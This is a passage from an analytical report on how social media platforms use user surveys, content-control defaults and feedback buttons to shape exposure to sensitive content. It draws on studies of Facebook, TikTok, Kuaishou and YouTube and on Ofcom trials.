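| Share of predicted matches that were real | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Share of real matches that it found | 45.4% | 66.1% |

These figures imply that about 39% of the surveyed videos matched the viewer's interests. A program that always answered "no match" would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the older rule. The survey model was clearly better. Its yes-or-no predictions had a correlation of about 0.4 with the survey answers, but more than a third of the videos it classed as matches were not matches.

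Some of this accuracy may come from recognising users who rate everything highly, which doesn't help to order one person's feed. TikTok's results suggest how much this can matter. When Yu and colleagues compared videos across all users, their final model scored a video that drew a complaint about sexual content higher than one that didn't about 80% of the time. They had too few survey answers to repeat this comparison within each person's feed, so they used reports and dislikes instead. The figure was then 68%.

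### Turning a prediction into a change of rank

The predictions also have to be calibrated, meaning that a predicted 10% chance of a complaint should come true about 10% of the time. If every prediction is too high by the same proportion, engineers can lower the weight that the predictions get in the ranking. Errors that differ between users are more serious. Yu and colleagues found that their original model predicted 15% too many complaints about sexual content overall, but 74% too few for the quarter of users least likely to answer surveys. After they corrected for who responds, the overall error fell to 2%, but predictions for that quarter were still 46% too low, so these users would get only about half the protection their answers called for.

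TikTok multiplies each predicted complaint by a weight and adds the results to the ranking score. Bakhshi and colleagues instead used the boost and demotion thresholds described earlier. They set the boost threshold so that 80% of "yes" predictions would be right, and the demotion threshold so that 60% of "no" predictions would be. Leaving aside neutral users, about 40% of the posts that qualified for demotion would therefore have received a favourable answer.

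Kuaishou uses survey answers to train its main ranking model. Clicks and watch time would normally outweigh the answers because there are so many more of them. Li and colleagues therefore gave the survey its own small set of parameters, which training on behaviour cannot alter. They then used pairs of videos to adjust the main model towards ranking the one with the better survey answer higher. One drawback is that outsiders could not judge the survey's influence by reading the ranking formula, because it contains no survey term.

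### Results from current systems

All the companies tested their systems by giving some users the new ranking and comparing them with users who kept the old one.

| System | What the survey asks | Survey answers | Use of the platform | Closest measure of sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | How far the video matches your interests | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% | Violations of platform rules −0.34% |
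| "Retentive Relevance" at Meta | How likely you are to return for more posts like this | Not reported | Sessions per user +0.03% | Reported content −1.36% |
| Kuaishou, two parts of the app | Whether you are satisfied with this video | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% | None |
| TikTok | Whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and why not | "Inappropriate" −2.1% | Retention +0.01% in a related test | Sexual complaints −1.4% in a related test |

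If the share of high ratings on Reels started at the 39% implied by the accuracy figures, a 5.4% increase would have taken it to about 41%, or only two more well-matched videos in every hundred. Engagement rose far more than in the other tests, but the figures are hard to compare because Meta does not say how long the test ran or which actions count as total engagement. Meta also uses the survey model earlier, to find candidate videos that suit a person's interests. This may help niche subjects more than reordering videos that the old system had already selected.

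Bakhshi and colleagues wanted a survey question that would predict whether people come back to a platform. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they collected 63,708 answers to a question about returning from users in 18 countries, along with answers to two older questions. They then predicted who would use the platform the next day, with and without each answer. Including the answer about returning raised accuracy from 78% to 83%. The older questions, which asked whether a video was worth people's time and whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.

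The videos with good answers may not have made people return, because someone who opens the app every evening can truthfully say "very likely" after almost any video. The researchers adjusted for the previous 28 days of activity, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Their 14-day live test is better evidence, and it found that sessions rose by only 0.03%, with a margin of error of 0.026. If sessions respond as slowly as Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues found for daily users, a two-week test captures about 28% of the eventual effect, which would then be about 0.11%.

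Negative feedback changed more in the same test, with taps on "not interested", for example, falling by 2.6%. But because the model's inputs included earlier negative feedback, part of the drop may have come from giving those signals more influence. A comparison group with a stronger penalty for predicted reports, but no survey, would show how much the survey contributed. The researchers also tracked quality and rule-breaking with automated classifiers, but they list no classifier measure among their significant results.

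TikTok's is the only one of these surveys with a direct question about sensitive content. Correcting for who responds reduced complaints about sexual content by 1.44%, or by 3.9% when Yu and colleagues weighted the answers to represent people who seldom reply. After launch, the whole system reduced "inappropriate" answers by 2.06%, reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. Complaints measure unwanted exposure, and Yu and colleagues do not report whether people saw fewer sexual videos in total, so TikTok could have redirected some of those videos to people who don't object to them.

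Pinterest uses surveys mainly to evaluate its ranking models. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, the company asks users about "inspiration" and "relevance" and uses the answers to test new models before launch and to diagnose problems. The institute's account includes no question wording, test results or measure of sensitive content, so it doesn't show how much the surveys changed people's feeds.

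The institute says surveys are "far from pervasive" in ranking because they take effort to design, produce noisy answers and can annoy people. But five of the seven platforms at the workshop Cunningham and colleagues wrote up already used predicted survey answers. The largest platforms can probably justify the effort more easily because they get more answers from the same response rate.

### What Facebook found in earlier tests

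Facebook began asking users "Is this post worth your time?" in 2019, according to Gupta's 2021 company announcement, *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking*. In 2020, it tested using predicted answers in its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days, according to a leaked document cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

The predictions may have relied heavily on engagement. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, lists a leaked launch announcement, "Civic Ranking: Engagement-Based Worth Your Time", which probably concerns the same system. If so, Facebook used the survey largely to learn which patterns of clicks, comments and shares go with posts people value. Those patterns can be enough to demote a false story that people share eagerly and later regret reading.

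Facebook also trained a model on negative feedback, such as taps on the X in the corner of a post. Users gave only about one negative reaction for every 200 positive ones. Adding the model to the ranking still reduced the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Scores on the "worth your time" survey rose by 3.3%, and scores for whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%.

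Cunningham and colleagues date this analysis to 2022, but it is probably older, because the whistleblower Frances Haugen had given the leaked documents to Congress in 2021, according to Cameron and colleagues. The ranking change was based on a button, and the survey was used only to check the result.

A third project conflicted most clearly with retention. Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), in *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, report that Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and demoted those posts. People saw less objectionable content but opened Facebook less often. The team then demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. Facebook approved this second version, which left more objectionable posts in people's feeds but did not reduce sessions or time spent.

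There is a plausible mathematical reason why the weaker version reduced sessions so little. A slight demotion mostly swaps posts that were nearly tied, so users lose little, while a strong one pushes down posts they wanted far more than the replacements. Suppose, as an invented example, that for each demoted post the reduction in bad posts is proportional to the strength of the demotion, and the loss of sessions rises with its square. Demoting 100 posts at a strength of 0.5 then gives a reduction of 50 and a loss of 25, while demoting 200 posts at a strength of 0.2 gives a reduction of 40 and a loss of 8. The broader, weaker demotion keeps 80% of the benefit with about a third of the loss.

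A Facebook spokesman told Roose and colleagues that the company never made a feed change solely because of its effect on time spent. But according to an internal summary of this experiment, the results were good except for the drop in sessions, which led the team to try something else. The reporters give no figures for either version and do not say how long the tests lasted. The results of Facebook's earlier test of removing quality terms changed direction over two years, so the loss of sessions might have shrunk or reversed if the company had waited.

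### How the choice of question decides the result

A platform might rank a crude joke higher if it asked viewers whether the joke matched their interests than if it asked whether the joke was good for the world. Bakhshi and colleagues compared questions that differ less sharply. Across users and subjects, answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" and 0.58 with matching interests. The correlation between returning and "worth your time" was 0.69 for motivational and educational videos but 0.51 for subjects such as celebrities and fashion, so replacing one question with the other would probably change the ranking more for celebrities and fashion.

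Answers to TikTok's question about suitability may not show what the viewer wants to see. A man who enjoys a lewd video may think that children shouldn't see it and answer "only for 18+". If he gives "sexually suggestive" as the reason, the system records a complaint about sexual content and may show him fewer such videos, although he never said that he wanted fewer. His answer would be better evidence for an age limit than for a change to his own feed.

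The choice of posts and answer options also matters. According to Gupta, Facebook planned in 2021 to look at posts with many angry reactions and ask people what kinds of posts they might want to see less of. Users could say which of these posts they disliked, but not which they enjoyed. Facebook's separate question about topics such as cooking or politics was more balanced because people could ask for more or less of a topic.

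Companies also choose survey questions for the results they produce. Facebook reportedly chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked misinformation. A 2020 internal document, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, described the question as a way to support models for demoting unwanted posts. Choosing a question this way is reasonable if the aim is to find misinformation. It is misleading if the company then presents the agreement between users' answers and its policy as independent support for the policy, because it rejected questions whose answers would have contradicted the policy.

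Other teams have judged their survey questions differently. Bakhshi and colleagues favoured a question that predicted return visits. Li and colleagues defended theirs partly because satisfied viewers also engaged more than usual with the video. Some agreement with behaviour is reassuring, since answers unrelated to anything people do might be random. But a company that insisted on close agreement would discard the answers that could correct a ranking based on engagement, which are the main reason to run a survey. If a company published every question it tried and how each would have changed the ranking, readers could see how far its conclusion depended on the wording.

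### Posts that disappoint and posts that people enjoy

Most of the reported improvements concern posts that disappoint or offend the people who see them. The 12% fall in misinformation is a result about low-quality content, and reports, dislikes and taps on "not interested" come from unhappy viewers. None of these measures shows what happened to nudity, swearing or partisan attacks that the audience liked.

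All of them could improve while total views of sensitive content rose, if the feed showed more of it to people who enjoy it. None of the companies has published how users rate sensitive posts compared with equally engaging posts that aren't sensitive, which would settle this.

The 8–10% fall in viral inflammatory content is the best evidence that survey-based ranking made something close to sensitive content less common. The fall came from a model that predicted whom a post would annoy, and widely shared political posts probably reach many people who dislike them. The same model might do little about an insulting post seen only by people who agree with it.

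The "bad for the world" test may be the closest to Cunningham's description of sensitive content, because demoting the posts reduced visits. If the posts had been mainly clickbait, showing fewer of them should have increased visits, at least eventually. The drop suggests that many people were returning for posts that other users, or perhaps they themselves, considered harmful. This evidence is only suggestive, because users could have counted anything from false rumours to depressing but accurate news as bad for the world.

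### Why satisfaction and well-being hardly move

Ranking changes shift people's ratings of individual posts much more readily than their opinions of the platform or of their lives. In 2018, in one of its largest ranking changes, Facebook began to favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and relatives. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal test in which the change raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between users with the new ranking and a group that had gone without it for six months. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months.

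Effects this small are hard to detect. By the usual statistical standards, a test needs about 6,300 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations. An effect of 0.01 would take about 157,000 answers per group. If 2% of people respond, as at Kuaishou, the platform would have to send the survey to nearly eight million people in each group. Facebook concluded in 2020 that its measures of sentiment were "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions".

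The 2018 well-being result is more informative than most null results because the survey was large. If the two groups were about equal in size, the survey could have reliably detected an average effect of about 0.02 standard deviations. The change in ranking therefore probably had little effect on the average user's well-being over those six months.

The average effect on well-being is likely to be small, because health, money and family matter far more than the order of posts, and the old and new feeds share many posts. A small average can also result from a large effect on a few people. If a change improved well-being by 0.3 standard deviations for one user in ten and did nothing for the rest, the average effect would be 0.03. Diet videos, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but bad for someone with an eating disorder.

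Experiments that compare individual users also miss effects that reach everyone. If a new ranking led newspapers and politicians to write less angrily, people in both the treatment and control groups would see the calmer posts, and the comparison would show no difference. Cunningham and colleagues therefore caution against reading the null results as proof that platforms have no effect on well-being or polarization.

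Survey questions about specific experiences give clearer answers than questions about general well-being. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but general well-being did not change. One platform at the workshop had found it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that making people happier in general was quite difficult. Another suggested asking users about a whole session, which covers more than a single post and is more closely tied to the feed than life satisfaction is.

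## How many people choose to see less sensitive content when they are asked?

A platform can let people choose how much sensitive content they see, instead of predicting their survey answers. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has tested this choice on mock social networks. In its main trial, 24% of adults chose "Reduced sensitive content" over "All content types" when neither option was pre-selected. The figure fell to 15% when Ofcom pre-selected "All content types", and rose to 42% in a follow-up that pre-selected "Reduced sensitive content".

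### The sign-up trial

*How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) reports the main trial, run in late 2023 with 3,500 UK adults. Participants signed up to an invented platform called WeConnect, chose a setting and scrolled through 24 posts. The full feed had 12 sensitive posts and the reduced feed had two. WeConnect then prompted participants to keep or change their setting.

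The sensitive posts showed hate, violence or misinformation. The trial did not include nudity or swearing, which people may be more likely to enjoy, so it covers only part of what Cunningham calls sensitive content.

The researchers randomly gave people different versions of the sign-up page. The table shows the main results, including how many sensitive posts the average user would see.

| Sign-up page | Chose or kept the reduced feed | Sensitive posts per user | Had the reduced setting after the review |
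|---|---|---|---|
| "All content types" pre-selected | 14.9% | 10.5 | 24.7% |
| Nothing pre-selected | 24.4% | 9.6 | 30.5% |
| Nothing pre-selected, examples shown | 29.4% | 9.1 | 35.1% |
| "Reduced sensitive content" pre-selected (follow-up) | 42% | 7.8 | – |

Putting examples of sensitive content on the page raised uptake by five points. Two other groups got the examples in a short tutorial. One of these groups could skip it, and most people in that group did. Neither group's choices differed significantly from those of people who had to click "Learn more" to see any examples. The examples also didn't improve people's scores when they later sorted eight posts into sensitive and not sensitive. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that people already knew roughly what the term meant, and that examples on the page made them think about it while choosing.

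People spent a median of six seconds on the choice, according to Ofcom's technical report on the trial, *Testing content controls to tackle online harms* (2024), and only 20 people clicked "Learn more". When Ofcom later asked which option would show more sensitive content, 75% answered correctly and 5% didn't know, which implies that about 20% picked the wrong one. Mistakes like this probably inflated the 24%. If people on each side are equally likely to choose the wrong option by mistake, the less popular option gains more people than it loses.

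### How many people follow the default?

Comparing the results under the two defaults gives a rough estimate of how many people have a preference. When the full feed was pre-selected, 15% of people switched to the reduced one, and when the reduced feed was pre-selected, 58% switched to the full one. If these people would have made the same choice under either default, the remaining 27% would keep whichever feed was pre-selected. When neither was pre-selected, about a third of this group chose the reduced feed.

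This estimate combines two experiments. The Behavioural Insights Team, which ran the trials with Ofcom, tested the reduced default separately after the main trial and treats the result as exploratory in *Are content controls the answer to helping people curate their online feeds*. The estimate also takes a single click as evidence of a preference, though some people may have clicked without much conviction.

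Still, inertia can't explain why 58% rejected the reduced feed. Ofcom's *Protective defaults for social media platforms* (2026) describes a July 2026 report on a trial of 3,201 adults and 5,717 children. Location, messaging and contact settings started at their most protective level, but none of them controlled sensitive content. About three-quarters of participants opened the settings page, and 92% of those who opened it left every default in place.

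The difference between 92% and 42% is partly due to how the trials worked. The 2026 platform had no messaging, for example, so participants had little reason to change who could message them. They also came across the settings while browsing, whereas WeConnect users had to deal with theirs at sign-up. But the difference also suggests that many people specifically dislike having their feed filtered.

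The same 2026 report says that a majority of adults in the earlier trial "retained defaults", giving a figure of 88%. This is the share who kept their setting at the later review, including people who had chosen it themselves. At sign-up, most people rejected the default that showed less sensitive content.

### Why people kept or changed their setting

After browsing, 87% of people in the group with nothing pre-selected kept their setting. Shakhina and colleagues had expected more people to change their setting in the group that started with the full feed pre-selected, because some people in that group had presumably accepted it without thinking. They found no significant difference, but with about 700 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a difference of four or five percentage points.

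The effect of the default shrank after the review. The gap between the two groups' uptake of the reduced feed fell from 9.5 points at sign-up to 5.8. Most of this narrowing would have happened even if both groups had switched at the same rates, because the default group had more people on the full feed who could leave it.

Across all versions, 3,069 people kept their setting and could give several reasons:

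| Reason for keeping the setting | Share |
|---|---|
| It was the right option for me | 48% |
| The content matched my expectations | 34% |
| I liked the content I saw | 26% |
| I was worried about missing content I'd like | 18% |
| I don't care about the content I see | 14% |
| I don't understand what changing it would do | 9% |

The 26% who liked what they saw may not have liked the sensitive posts. Some of them had kept the reduced feed, and even in the full feed half the posts were harmless, so a person could have enjoyed those and put up with the rest.

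Other people kept the full feed on principle. One participant disagreed with just about everything in it but believed in freedom of speech, and another thought it was better to be aware of views they might not share. If a survey had asked these people about individual posts, they might well have rejected the hateful ones. Their survey answers would then conflict with their setting, although both would be sincere.

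People who switched to the reduced feed had different reasons from those who switched to the full feed. Of the 320 who switched to the reduced feed, 43% said they had seen content that upset them. Of the 111 who switched to the full feed, 65% were curious to see what would change. Some of those who were curious might have switched back once they had found out.

### How much less would people see?

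Since the full feed held 12 sensitive posts and the reduced feed held two, each person who chooses the reduced feed sees ten fewer. If u is the share of people who choose it, then:

average sensitive posts per user = 12 − 10u

Changing the default from full to reduced raises u from about 15% to 42%. The average falls by about a quarter, from 10.5 posts to 7.8, and prevalence falls from 44% of the feed to 33%.

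If the three-group estimate is right, this entire reduction occurs among the 27% who accept either feed. Under both defaults, the 15% who insist on the reduced feed see two sensitive posts and the 58% who insist on the full feed see 12.

The effect on unwanted exposure depends on what the 27% who follow the default would prefer, and the page with nothing pre-selected is the best available guide. Compared with that page, the full default shows ten extra sensitive posts to about 10 in every 100 people, who would have chosen to avoid them. The reduced default removes ten posts for about 18 in every 100 people, who would have chosen the full feed. A regulator could reasonably prefer the reduced default if it thought that seeing an upsetting post was worse than missing one. But it would be relying on its own judgment of harm, because more of the people who follow the default choose the full feed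 than the reduced one when nothing is pre-selected.

On a real platform, total views of sensitive content would probably fall by less, because personalised feeds already show less of it to the people most likely to choose a reduced setting. Suppose people who want the full feed see 40 sensitive posts a month and the others see 10. If 42% of users choose a setting that removes five-sixths of their sensitive posts, as WeConnect's did, total views fall by 13%, compared with 35% if everyone had started with the same number.

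### One switch or several?

Ofcom's *Unlocking choice* (2025) reports a later trial with more than 3,650 adults. When people had a "granular" choice, with finer settings than a single switch, over seven in ten used the controls to reduce their exposure to sensitive content. Changing the wording had no effect. Visual cues led more people to choose safer settings, but people sometimes found the cues less trustworthy.

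The seven in ten may not want much less sensitive content than the people in the first trial. If the figure counts everyone who reduced at least one kind of content, it will tend to rise with the number of kinds on offer. Suppose, as an invented example, that a page lists five kinds and each person has a 24% chance of reducing each one, independently of the others. The share who reduce at least one is then:

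1 − 0.76⁵ = 75%

The number of people who change a setting is a poor measure of how much sensitive content they remove. If the five kinds are equally common and each setting removes five-sixths of its posts, the average user still sees 9.6 sensitive posts, the same as with a single switch that 24% of people use. In reality, someone who dislikes violence is probably more likely to dislike hate too, so fewer than 75% would change at least one of the five settings. People may also have reduced several kinds at once, in which case the finer settings could have lowered exposure considerably.

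Finer settings can remove the posts each person wants hidden, even if the total doesn't change. Someone can hide violence and keep everything else, so people who fear missing out have less reason to refuse the whole filter. Finer settings also help when people disagree with the platform about what is sensitive. In the sign-up trial, 80% of participants classed a violent video as sensitive, but only 58% did so for a link to an inaccurate blog post and 52% for a video expressing misogynistic views. A person could therefore choose "Reduced sensitive content" without expecting it to affect misinformation.

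Ofcom's *Exploring how internet users navigate sensitive and harmful content* (2026) reports online discussions with 75 adults, who generally preferred granular choices. They worried that filters would make mistakes, reflect the platform's biases or leave them in echo chambers. When asked about hatred of their own group, participants often wanted to know what people were saying, and some wanted to be able to support the targets. Many preferred posts to be covered by a warning screen rather than removed, although some admitted the warning might tempt them to look.

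The study deliberately recruited mostly people from groups that online hate often targets, so it can't measure how common these views are. But it shows why someone might keep a hateful post in their feed without liking it.

Some evidence also favours simple choices. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling active choices online* (2021), which reports a British government trial, found that bundles of settings helped people choose in line with their preferences and understand the consequences. But it warned that bundles could make choosing harder for people whose preferences fit none of them. A "sensitive content" bundle is likely to have this problem, since people in the survey by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues enjoyed the swearing but not the hatred.

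### Children and the word "harmful"

About half of the children in an Ofcom trial chose not to be recommended harmful content when no option was preselected. *Testing user controls with children* (2025) describes the trial, in which 2,403 people aged 13 to 17 signed up to a mock video platform called VidScroll. They could choose "Show all content types" or "Don't recommend harmful content".

| Sign-up page | Chose or kept "Don't recommend" |
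|---|---|
| Nothing pre-selected | 51% |
| Nothing pre-selected, order of options reversed | 54% |
| Order reversed, "Don't recommend" pre-selected | 69% |
| The same, with a message that the content would still be available | 63% |

Children chose protection about twice as often as adults did in the WeConnect trial, but the trials differed in more than age. "Harmful" is a stronger word than "sensitive" and implies the content is bad for the viewer. A parent also gave consent, handed over the device and took it back afterwards. Two of the few children who wrote their own reasons mentioned a parent's rules or approval. The 51% may therefore include children who chose what they thought an adult would want.

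The message was probably meant to reassure children that they could still find the content, but it seems to have made the protective option less popular. The six-point drop was significant only at the 10% level. It came from boys, whose uptake fell from 68% to 55%, while girls' uptake barely changed. Ofcom did not correct the gender comparison for multiple comparisons, so the difference between boys and girls could be partly chance. If it is real, some boys may have accepted the default until the message drew their attention to what the default would hide.

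In Ofcom's *Boosting Children's Safety Online* (2025), the main reasons children gave for choosing all content were wanting to see what was on the platform (56%), knowing they could change the setting later (41%), and not wanting to miss content their friends might see (32%). Fewer said they were curious about harmful content. On the page with nothing pre-selected and the original order, 14% of those who chose all content gave this reason, or about 7% of everyone who saw that page. Some children may not have admitted this curiosity, but most of those who chose all content seem to have had other reasons.

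Children also rated a choice between seeing and not seeing harmful content as more useful than a choice with three or more levels. Younger users may therefore not share the adults' enthusiasm for finer settings.

### Do most people want sensitive content, or not care?

The Behavioural Insights Team concludes that most users don't seem to have strong preferences about their content settings. Shakhina and colleagues suggest that this may be true of some users. In a separate trial, summarised in Ofcom's *Behavioural insights to empower social media users* (2024), 4% of people checked their settings while browsing without a prompt. Prompts raised this to between 17% and 23%. A message about how easy the settings were to change worked better than one about taking control. Prompts also worked slightly better after people had seen sensitive posts than before.

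These results show little interest in adjusting settings, but people who leave them alone may still have a preference, since someone who is happy with the full feed has no reason to open the settings page. Ofcom asked social media users in the sign-up trial what had stopped them from changing such settings on real platforms. The most common answer, given by 31%, was that they were happy with what they saw.

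Making a tool easier to use doesn't necessarily attract new users either. Ofcom's *User empowerment and content control tools* (2025) reports that when a "Hide Post" button was easier to reach, people hid more posts, but the number of people using the button didn't increase. People also blocked and reported less, but follow-up prompts and feedback more than reversed that decline.

Indifference is therefore a good explanation for the roughly 27% who followed the default, but not for the 58% who rejected the reduced feed. Most adults in these trials preferred an unfiltered feed. Their reasons, such as curiosity, free speech, distrust of filters and fear of missing out, mostly concern the filter itself. Preferring an unfiltered feed does not establish Cunningham's claim that users often like sensitive content, because someone can refuse a filter and still dislike much of what it would remove.

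Defaults can also change how much people see without changing what they decide. Ofcom's *Default effects and alert messages* (2023) describes a trial of a mock video platform that either played or skipped videos it had flagged as harmful. According to Ofcom's later summary, significantly more of the 2,800 adults avoided harmful content when the platform skipped those videos automatically. When the videos played automatically, a similar number of people skipped them, but many watched part of the video first. Some of those views were probably unwanted, even though people could have avoided them with a click.

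### Would people choose the same way on a real platform?

WeConnect differed from a real platform in ways that could have raised or lowered the 24%. Half of its full feed was sensitive, probably far more than most people normally see, which should have encouraged people to switch at the review. But participants spent a median of only 95 seconds on 24 posts, about four seconds each, and six of the posts were videos. Many people probably skimmed past the hate and violence and had little reason to object.

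Ofcom also left out material about suicide and self-harm because it might have caused serious distress. People who choose a reduced feed mainly to avoid such posts would have had less reason to do so on WeConnect. On the other hand, everyone with the same setting saw the same posts, while a real platform would tailor sensitive posts to each person's tastes. A fan of violent films might value a personalised full feed much more than a generic one.

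The sample may also be missing the people who objected most to sensitive content. The consent form warned participants that they might see such content, and they could click "Withdraw" at any time and still be paid. Of the 5,313 people who reached WeConnect after passing the first checks, about a third do not appear in the final results, because they left later or failed checks on attention and speed. Many of them probably lost interest, but if some left to avoid upsetting posts, the 24% is too low.

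The review is weaker evidence than the sign-up choice because WeConnect's feed had already ended and the trial went straight on to survey questions, so the choice had little effect on participants. On a real platform, someone who kept an unsuitable setting would see its effects every day and might eventually change it. They might also forget the setting existed, particularly if it made little difference. In Ofcom's *Fewer than half of social media users find content controls effective* (2024), 38% of people who had used real controls said their experience improved, and almost half noticed no change.

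Ofcom considers the differences between versions of the page more reliable than the percentages. The evidence that a default can greatly change uptake is therefore stronger than the evidence that 24% of adults want less sensitive content. The comparison with the 42% figure needs more caution because that figure comes from a separate experiment.

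## Do the buttons and written requests given to users change what they see?

In Ofcom's trials, everyone had to accept or change a setting, and the setting removed exactly the content the researchers had designed it to remove. On real platforms, a "not interested" button often sits behind a menu where few people look, and the platform decides how much weight to give a tap. The effect of a control therefore depends on how many people use it and how much it changes their feeds.

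### How many people use the controls?

Workshop participants told Cunningham and colleagues that, on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users actively use ranking controls other than the follow button. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1% and 10% of users opted out of the ranked feed. According to an internal Meta document from 2021, disclosed in a Massachusetts court case, only 0.72% of people hid the like counts on posts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left the counts hidden when that was the default.

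When users had to opt in to hide like counts, 0.72% did so, but when the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. The other 65% turned them back on, so most of the people who ignored the opt-in setting probably wanted to see the counts. About a third would have accepted either default, which is close to the 27% in Ofcom's trials. Low use of a control can therefore mean that people like what they already have, though this may be less true of violent videos than of like counts.

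Some people don't know that the controls exist. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) surveyed 300 American adults and adjusted the answers to match the age and gender of YouTube's adult users. About 44% did not know about YouTube's "Not interested" button, and 65% did not know about "Don't recommend channel". Of those who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it to try to avoid them.

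Together, these figures imply that nearly half of the people who get unwanted recommendations have used the button at some point. Platforms report only a few per cent, but they were describing active use, and many people may have tapped the button once or twice and then forgotten about it.

Teenagers seem to use optional tools even less. Use of screen-time tools, break reminders and parental controls is below 2% among minors, according to internal company documents described in Techwalla's *Ofcom Says TikTok YouTube Child Safety Measures Fall Short*. Those tools limit time or contact and don't change the ranking, so their use is only a rough guide to how teenagers use feed controls.

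Platforms can raise these numbers. Some introduce the controls at sign-up, prompt people to use them, or place a button on every post. One platform at the workshop had increased participation as much as tenfold.

### Why a useful button can barely change prevalence

Suppose that the people who use a control see as much sensitive content as everyone else. If u is the share of users who use it and r is the reduction in their own exposure, then:

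relative fall in prevalence = u × r

If 3% of users halve their exposure to sensitive posts, prevalence falls by 3% × 50% = 1.5%, for example from 10% of views to 9.85%. If those users had been seeing three times the average amount, the fall would still be only 4.5%.

Unwanted exposure falls by more. If 30% of users object to sensitive posts and only objectors use the control, then a tenth of the objectors have halved their exposure. If all objectors started with the same number of unwanted views, the total falls by 5%. The people who used the control are much better off, but the other nine-tenths of the objectors see what they saw before.

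This arithmetic leaves out what a platform learns from the taps. Meta (2022) said that "Show more" and "Show less" produced far fewer data points than likes, so its engineers trained a model to predict people's preferences and added the predictions to the ranking. One person's tap can then affect the feed of someone who has never used the button. Facebook's earlier model of negative feedback worked this way and cut viral inflammatory content by 8–10%. A button's indirect effect on prevalence may therefore be several times larger than its direct effect.

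### Two studies of YouTube's buttons

The largest study of feedback buttons, Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (2022), found that they did little. Volunteers installed a browser extension that randomly assigned them to one of six groups. In five groups, the extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube's recommendations. In four of these, pressing the button secretly sent YouTube a "dislike", a "not interested", a "don't recommend channel" or a request to remove the video from the user's watch history. In the fifth group the button did nothing, and the sixth group had no button.

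The study ran from December 2021 to June 2022 and covered 22,722 people and about 568 million recommendations. Mozilla called a recommendation "bad" if it resembled a video that the person had already rejected. Research assistants rated about 44,000 pairs of videos for similarity, and a machine-learning model classified the rest. Based on the assistants' ratings, "don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of bad recommendations and "not interested" prevented 11%.

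Liu and colleagues tested the same buttons in August 2022 and got almost the opposite result. They created 140 test accounts and gave each one a topic: the far-right "alt-right" movement, criticism of religion, left-wing politics or right-wing politics. Each account watched up to half an hour of each of 40 videos on its topic, then tried 40 times to remove the topic using a single method. For example, an account using "Not interested" looked for a video from a channel on its topic, pressed the button and refreshed the homepage.

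The "Not interested" button cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations from an average of 28.5% to 3.5%. The average reduction across the four topics was 88%. In accounts that only refreshed the page, the share rose slightly.

The table compares the two studies and adds survey respondents' ratings of how well each control had worked for them, from 1 to 5.

| Control | Similar videos prevented (Mozilla) | Cut in topic's share of homepage (Liu and colleagues) | Users' rating |
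|---|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% | 4.1 |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% | 3.8 |
| Dislike a recommended video | 12% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% | 3.4 |

The percentages for the test accounts are imprecise. Each combination of topic and method had only five accounts, and the researchers recorded ten homepage recommendations per account, so one video changes a topic's share by two percentage points. But random error this small can't explain the difference between 11% and 88%.

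### Why the two studies disagree

The test accounts pressed the button far more often than the Mozilla volunteers. Volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each, across all subjects, in almost seven months, and any similar video recommended after a single press counted as a failure. A test account could press the button up to 40 times on one topic in a few hours. If each press removed 11% of the similar videos still being recommended, 18 presses on the same topic would remove about 88% of them. The two results could both be right if the effect of repeated presses builds up in this way.

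Unlike the test accounts, which stopped watching videos on their topic, real people may also keep watching what they have rejected. A volunteer who rejected one political rant could watch another that evening. Mozilla's *Quantitative study* accepts that later behaviour might justify some of the recommendations it counted as bad, and that a single tap perhaps shouldn't suppress a whole topic. Volunteers, including those in the placebo group, could also use YouTube's own buttons, which would have narrowed the differences between groups.

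Mozilla combined homepage recommendations with those in the sidebar beside a playing video. Liu and colleagues analysed them separately and found that no method significantly reduced the unwanted topic in the sidebar. With "Not interested", the topic's average share there went from 30% to 31%. They always checked the sidebar beside a video on the unwanted topic, and they suggest that the video being watched influences the sidebar more than anything the user did earlier. Someone who wants fewer political videos can clear them from the homepage, but will probably see more in the sidebar whenever they play one.

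"Don't recommend channel" may have done well in Mozilla's study because very similar videos often come from the same channel. In the test accounts, it removed nearly all videos from the blocked channels, but other channels on the same topic still filled 16–24% of the homepage.

In one of Mozilla's examples, a user removed from their history a video about what happened to the bones of a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. Over the next three months, YouTube recommended dozens of videos with similarly worded titles, about people who had drunk a lava lamp or swallowed a fishbone. If a single channel made them all, as the titles suggest, "Don't recommend channel" might have stopped them at once.

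The users' ratings match Mozilla's study on which two controls work best, which suggests that the study is closer to ordinary experience. The test accounts better show what a persistent user could achieve, but most people aren't that persistent. Even among Mozilla's volunteers, who had installed software for this purpose, only about a third of those with a "Stop Recommending" button ever pressed it, assuming the six groups were equal in size.

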